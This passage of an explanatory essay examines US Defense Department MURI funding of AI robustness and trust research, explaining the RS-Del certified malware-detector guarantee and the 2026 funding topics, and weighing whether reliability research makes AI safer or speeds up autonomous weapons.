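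The Navy was not their only backer, and a success is easy to pick out forty years later. Nobody has counted the unfashionable ideas that DoD turned down. Still, the case is evidence against the view that military funders pay only for what is popular or immediately useful. In the 2017 and 2018 solicitations, DoD officials asked for alternatives to the neural networks their predecessors had helped to support.

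### Dependence as leverage

A university that relies on DoD money may also find it hard to refuse requests that have little to do with the content of research. Carnegie Mellon got 42% of its research funding from DoD, according to a 2023 presentation by the university that Widder and colleagues cite. It ranked third among all universities in DoD funding. The 42% covers all DoD funding, of which MURI grants can be only a small part.

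Carnegie Mellon does limit military research. Its policy normally requires that researchers be free to publish, and it places most restricted military work in semi-autonomous units. Members of its computer science school have also distinguished weapons research from "non-weapons R&D". But they counted Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it. It is unclear whether a university with less DoD money would make the distinction in the same way.

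DoD, now called the Department of War, used its leverage openly in August 2026, when it ordered 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions that it considers a security risk. They had to report by August 31 and end any problematic partnerships to "maintain eligibility for future federal research funding". DoD did not name the universities, but an official gave a list to DefenseScoop, which published it in *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries*. The list omits Carnegie Mellon but includes MIT, Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, which all have large AI departments.

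The order relied on a list of 130 foreign institutions, most of them Chinese, that DoD had updated in July. The American Council on Education, which represents college presidents, helped develop the first version during Donald Trump's first term. Its vice president, Sarah Spreitzer, objected that DoD was implying wrongdoing without evidence (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, Associated Press). She said most of the council's members had already moved away from research with the listed institutions, and she worried that DoD would hold universities liable for partnerships older than the list.

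According to DoD, all 30 universities complied. Newsroom America carried DoD's account in *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), and the report by Peck is consistent with it. DoD counted more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some were precautionary and ended relationships with organizations that were not on the list. DoD praised seven universities, including Penn State and the University of Texas at Austin, for moving quickly.

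The order did not mention MURI, but its threat covered all future federal research funding, so a university that refused to comply could have lost the chance to win a MURI grant. DoD says every university complied, and there is no sign that any MURI team lost its money.

The Department of Defense also has a standing rule against funding any fundamental research project that involves collaboration with listed institutions or their employees, or that uses the institutions' equipment. MURI teams presumably have to follow this rule.

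Both measures restrict whom researchers work with, not what they study. Over time, though, the first can affect the second, because a scientist who loses a collaborator may also lose the data or skills that a project needs. Experts told Times Higher Education that the erosion of research ties hurts both countries (*Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*, 2026). How much AI research has changed as a result is unknown. DoD's decision to end three projects on AI and defense policy, which one of the researchers described in Breaking Defense, is more direct evidence that the department can stop work on a topic.

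The dispute with Brown University had a different cause. In October 2026, DoD ended a partnership that had let Brown and the Naval War College, both in Rhode Island, collaborate on research, teaching and fellowships since 2014. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the decision in November and accused Brown of being even more ideologically biased than Harvard and Columbia, according to *DOD Ends Partnership Between Brown, Naval War College* (Blake 2026, Inside Higher Ed).

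The 30 universities could keep their eligibility by meeting a stated condition, but Hegseth objected to Brown's general outlook, which a university cannot easily change through an audit. Brown was not among the 30, and Blake reported no loss of research grants from MURI or any other program. A Brown spokesman said it was "unclear" to what extent the university could continue working with the college, but that Brown remained committed to research on issues important to the armed forces.

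## Does defense-funded work on robustness and trust make AI safer?

Some MURI grants pay for research on making AI reliable, and defenders of the program count these in its favor. Their argument has three premises:

1. Unreliable AI causes accidents.
2. MURI pays for open research on making AI reliable.
3. Anyone can use the results.

Defenders of the funding conclude that it makes AI safer. Their conclusion depends partly on two assumptions they don't always state: that nobody else would have paid for the research, and that reliable AI does less harm in military hands than it prevents elsewhere.

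Few people dispute the first premise. In *Penn Engineering and CHOP Researchers Receive $6 Million Grant* (2020), Lerner described how someone could subtly alter a speed-limit sign so that a self-driving car no longer recognizes it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) divides the field into four problems: proving that a system meets its specification, choosing the right specification, keeping intruders out, and letting people correct the system once it is running. These problems cover accidents and attacks, but a weapon could do well on all four and still kill people its owner had no right to kill.

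### Three MURI projects

In 2021 the Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million over five years to a team of eight from Northeastern, Johns Hopkins, Berkeley and Michigan. The team's leader, the Northeastern engineer Mario Sznaier, wanted AI that can "guarantee that under no conditions will humans be harmed", according to *AI can’t land a plane on the Hudson River in an emergency* (Ramjug, 2021). He said current AI could not have landed the airliner that came down safely on the Hudson in 2009, because nobody had trained it for that. His military example was a drone that has been shot at and must determine whether it can "complete the mission and still return home".

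The team combines machine learning with control theory, which works well for predictable systems such as cruise control. The University of Michigan's *$7.5M MURI to make dynamic AI smarter and safer* uses parallel parking to explain what each approach contributes. A self-parking system needs a memory of how far the car has got to determine whether it should go forward or back, and a simple feedforward neural network has no such memory. Control theory can show in advance that this kind of network will fail. Necmiye Ozay's group at Michigan received $900,000 of the grant, partly to work out which tasks suit which approach.

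The team includes biologists who study electric fish. One species, the glass knifefish, makes quick back-and-forth movements as it stays inside a moving shelter, and makes more of them in the dark. *An observability result related to active sensing* (2022) gives a mathematical reason for these movements. In a simplified model of the fish, an animal that stops moving can lose the information it needs to keep track of its position. *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* (2026) treats such movements as an inevitable result of steering with sensors that adapt to a constant signal. A robot with similar sensors might also have to move to sense its surroundings.

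Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin-Madison leads a project on cybersecurity teams that combine human analysts with machine learning "bots". The bots filter intrusion logs and suspicious files, and the researchers study how the whole team can withstand an attacker who keeps adapting. They planned to build detectors that are hard to fool, model how analysts reach decisions, and produce explanations of what the bots are doing, according to the university's *Building better human-bot cybersecurity teams*.

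The U.S. Army's *Army awards grants to seven academic teams* (2021) gives no total for the project, but says awards that year typically paid $1.25 million a year for three years, with an option for two more. Over all five years, that would come to $6.25 million. Three of the seven universities are Australian, and an Australian defence fund pays for their part, as Macquarie University's *US-Australia research partnership to enable AI bot and human teamwork* (2021) explains.

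In 2020, the Army awarded $6 million over five years to the third project, at the University of Pennsylvania. Insup Lee led a group of computer scientists and a child psychiatry researcher. They wanted machines to learn more like children, by building new concepts on old ones, and hoped that dust on a lens, a change from day to night, or a deliberate attack would then be less likely to confuse the machines. They applied under the 2020 topic on adversarial machine learning, one of the calls that Widder and colleagues analyzed.

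There are two versions of the abstract for Penn's *Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks*. In the proposal to the Army, Lee, Bastani and colleagues wrote that autonomous systems "can revolutionize the battlefield" and offered to test their methods on a robot standing in for future military machines. The PRECISE Center's version, on the website of Lee's laboratory, is nearly the same but omits the references to the battlefield, so that "intelligent battlefield services" is just "intelligent services". The science is the same in both, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the Army's interest changed the research.

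The project has ended, and its results include both military and civilian uses. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Project Overview & Accomplishments*, robots went on scavenger hunts under attack as a "battlefield surrogate", while another method improved the accuracy of medical labeling by 17–28%. One result that civilians can readily use is *TRAQ* (2023), a method for language models that look up documents before they answer. It produces a set of answers and guarantees that, with high probability, at least one is correct. Because the set may also contain wrong answers, a smaller set is more useful, and the University of Pennsylvania reports a 16.2% reduction in its size.

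The second premise therefore holds, but funding for reliability also pays for advances in capability. Another Penn method made learning some tasks 82.5% faster, which is useful for unsafe tasks as well as safe ones.

### What a robustness guarantee covers

It can be hard to tell which papers a MURI grant paid for. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021), by a member of the Northeastern team, acknowledges a Navy grant by number but doesn't name the program. By contrast, *RS-Del* (2023), by Huang, Marchant and other members of the Wisconsin-led team, explicitly acknowledges an Army MURI grant and the Australian government's counterpart grant. The paper is about proving that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, is robust.

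A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x* within radius *r* if

*f*(*x* + *d*) = *f*(*x*) for every disturbance *d* no larger than *r*.

For an image, *d* might be a change in the brightness of some pixels. For a computer file, Huang and colleagues measured *d* as the smallest number of bytes an attacker must insert, delete or replace.

The definition does not require *f*(*x*) to be correct, so a program that labels every file harmless is perfectly robust even though it never detects a harmful one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which the guarantee holds.

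RS-Del protects a malware detector by randomly deleting most of the bytes from many copies of a file, classifying what remains of each copy, and taking a vote. It deletes each byte with a probability of, for example, 99.5%. If an attacker replaces *r* bytes, the chance that a copy loses all of them is 0.995^*r*, and such a copy looks just like one made from the original file. The attack can reduce the winning side's share of the vote by at most 1 − 0.995^*r*. If the vote was unanimous, the winner keeps at least half as long as 0.995^*r* ≥ 1/2, which allows up to 138 replaced bytes. Huang and colleagues proved that the same bound covers insertions and deletions. Because the program estimates the vote from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

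On one collection of Windows files, the median guarantee at this setting covered edits of up to 137 bytes. The detector classified 96.5% of unaltered files correctly, compared with 98.9% for the unprotected version. For 91% of files, its classification was correct and guaranteed not to change under edits of up to 128 bytes. That size matters in practice because when the researchers ran a set of industry detection rules, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

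Deleting 99.9% of bytes strengthened the protection, extending the median guarantee to 688 bytes, but cut accuracy to 83.7%. On a second collection, a guarantee of only 22 bytes lowered accuracy by almost seven percentage points. The 137-byte guarantee typically covers changes to about 0.06% of a file and does not apply if an attacker can change more. The protected detector still did better than the unprotected one against four of six published attacks that had no limit on edits.

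The same mathematics supports both sides of the debate, as an invented example shows. A carmaker's road-sign classifier is guaranteed to give the same answer when up to 500 pixels change, so stickers that alter 300 pixels of a stop sign cannot affect its answer. An arms maker trains a classifier of the same design to recognize tanks and gets the same guarantee, so 300 pixels of camouflage cannot hide a tank. Nothing in *f*, *x*, *d* or *r* refers to what the system is for. If the second classifier mistakes a school bus for a tank, the guarantee makes that wrong answer harder to change.

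The third premise, that anyone can use the results, is also true. The code for RS-Del is public, and four of its six authors have since adapted the method to ordinary text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate as texts get longer, because a long text can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still make sense. In tests on restaurant and film reviews, spam, and unreliable news, its average guarantee was more than 50% larger than that of earlier methods, and its accuracy on unaltered text was at most two percentage points lower. Both a company that filters spam and a military contractor could use this work.

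### Two topics from the 2026 competition

The two fiscal 2026 topics closest to safety differ considerably. Topic 14, on evaluating generative AI, could almost have come from a civilian agency. The Department of Defense official behind it wants quick, rigorous tests that work on any trained model, followed by continuous monitoring for declining performance and tampering. The tests should check whether answers are accurate, consistent when a user rephrases the question, or misleading. The official also suggests borrowing from medicine, since doctors can detect brain disorders without fully understanding the brain.

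The official also asks which evaluations people can safely leave to other AI systems. Human standards might hold back models whose solutions people cannot follow, but models that evaluate themselves might produce "an AI Frankenstein". The topic text describes no military use. According to it, only a handful of companies can afford enough human evaluators, and their process is not very transparent. That is a reasonable case for public funding from any agency.

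Topic 2, on machine ethics, is much more closely tied to combat. Officials want mathematical ways to build ethical codes into systems that learn. The codes must allow rapid decisions and fit into compact platforms "for autonomous systems of potential use by the DoD". The research should go well beyond bias, fairness and transparency, "which are not of interest here". The reading list includes a book on the law of war and a 2009 report by Ronald Arkin and two colleagues on an "ethical governor", software meant to constrain an autonomous system's use of lethal force.

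The exclusion may only mean that officials think other programs already cover bias and transparency. It is still odd for military systems, because a system that misidentifies some groups of people more often than others is biased, and investigators need transparency to find out why a system attacked the wrong target. Officials also accept that a team may not fully validate its approach during the grant. A working governor could prevent unlawful strikes, but an army needs one only if its machines can attack on their own.

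### Does trust speed up autonomous weapons?

The main objection is that research on trust removes an obstacle to fielding autonomous weapons. Commanders have good reason to avoid a weapon that might fire on their own troops, but they lose that reason if researchers make it dependable.

Widder and colleagues quote a 2022 DARPA call that supports this view. The call responded to a 2016 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises DoD, and described trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". It covered surveillance, logistics, planning and command, and officials hoped to speed up missions and keep soldiers farther from danger. Widder and colleagues argue that such partnerships between soldiers and machines make it easier to justify automating weapons further. The call was not for MURI, but it shows that DoD officials treated lack of trust as a barrier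 to adoption.

Defenders can reply that armed forces will field these weapons anyway, much as Gregory Allen argued about military AI in general. If they are right, withholding reliability research would leave the same number of weapons in use and make them more likely to hit the wrong people.

Both sides could be partly right. The accidental harm from a weapon is roughly the number of times an army uses it multiplied by the average accidental harm per use. Reliability research lowers the harm per use but may lead the army to use the weapon more often. If the research cut accidental harm per use by 90%, the army would have to use the weapon more than ten times as often before total accidental harm rose. Critics would also count the people a reliable weapon kills on purpose, so by their count a much smaller increase in use would raise the total harm.

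The MURI calls partly support each side. DoD's early wariness of deep learning suggests that unreliability did hold the department back, at least in what it funded. Its later acceptance of AI despite the technology's flaws fits the defenders' reply better, though neither shows what commanders do with a finished weapon.

DoD's testing and fielding records would be better evidence. They would support the objection if the department had held back weapons that failed reliability tests, then fielded them after fixing them. Evidence that it had fielded weapons despite their failing the same tests, because they were urgently needed in a war, would support the reply. Investigators would also need figures on how often forces used each weapon and how many people it harmed by mistake, before and after the improvement. Much of this information is probably secret.

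Neither side's argument covers the risk that people will come to trust a system more than it deserves. The Wisconsin-led team wants explanations that help analysts so that "they will trust the ML model and reduce manual effort". That helps if the model is usually right. But if its explanations are just as persuasive when it is wrong, analysts will check less and miss more of its mistakes. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by giving analysts both correct and incorrect advice, with and without explanations, and counting how often they follow it. A similar experiment with targeting software would be better evidence about safety than a survey of how much soldiers trust it.

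### Would civilian money buy the same research?

If a civilian agency would have paid for this research anyway, MURI deserves less credit for it. The best comparison is the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up with $10 million. UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists the center's aims as defending trained models against inputs designed to fool them, developing training methods that resist manipulation, and studying abuses such as fake content and the theft of models.

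The first two aims are close to those of the Penn and Wisconsin-led projects. Penn State, which leads the center, and two of its partners, Wisconsin and UC San Diego, also belong to the Wisconsin-led MURI team. Kamalika Chaudhuri heads San Diego's part of the center. She also received $750,000 of the MURI money for work that would build partly on her earlier research on defenses, according to UC San Diego's *Computer Science Professor Will Help Defend Human-Bot Teams Against Adversaries* (2021).

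NSF's interest goes beyond one center. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) describes an NSF call that year for research on learning systems whose safety can be ensured "with high levels of confidence", a goal close to Sznaier's.

Civilian funders clearly do support this kind of research, but it is less clear that they would have funded these particular projects. NSF's budget is also limited, and recent cuts make it less likely to pick up work that DoD drops. A civilian reviewer might not have wanted some of the more military research, such as Penn's battlefield robots, but other parts would have needed little change. *AdaptDel* is a small example. It credits the Australian Research Council, a civilian agency, for part of its funding and does not mention MURI. It keeps the central idea of *RS-Del* but applies it to reviews, spam and news instead of malware. Defense money helped pay for *RS-Del*,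 so the example shows that civilian funders will continue such work but leaves open whether they would have started it.

If the money moved to NSF, researchers would no longer have to argue for military relevance, and the move might bring back questions that topic 2 excludes, such as bias. It would do little to keep the results out of weapons, since DoD can read NSF-funded papers too. Critics who think reliability research speeds up autonomous weapons therefore have some reason to worry about the civilian center as well.
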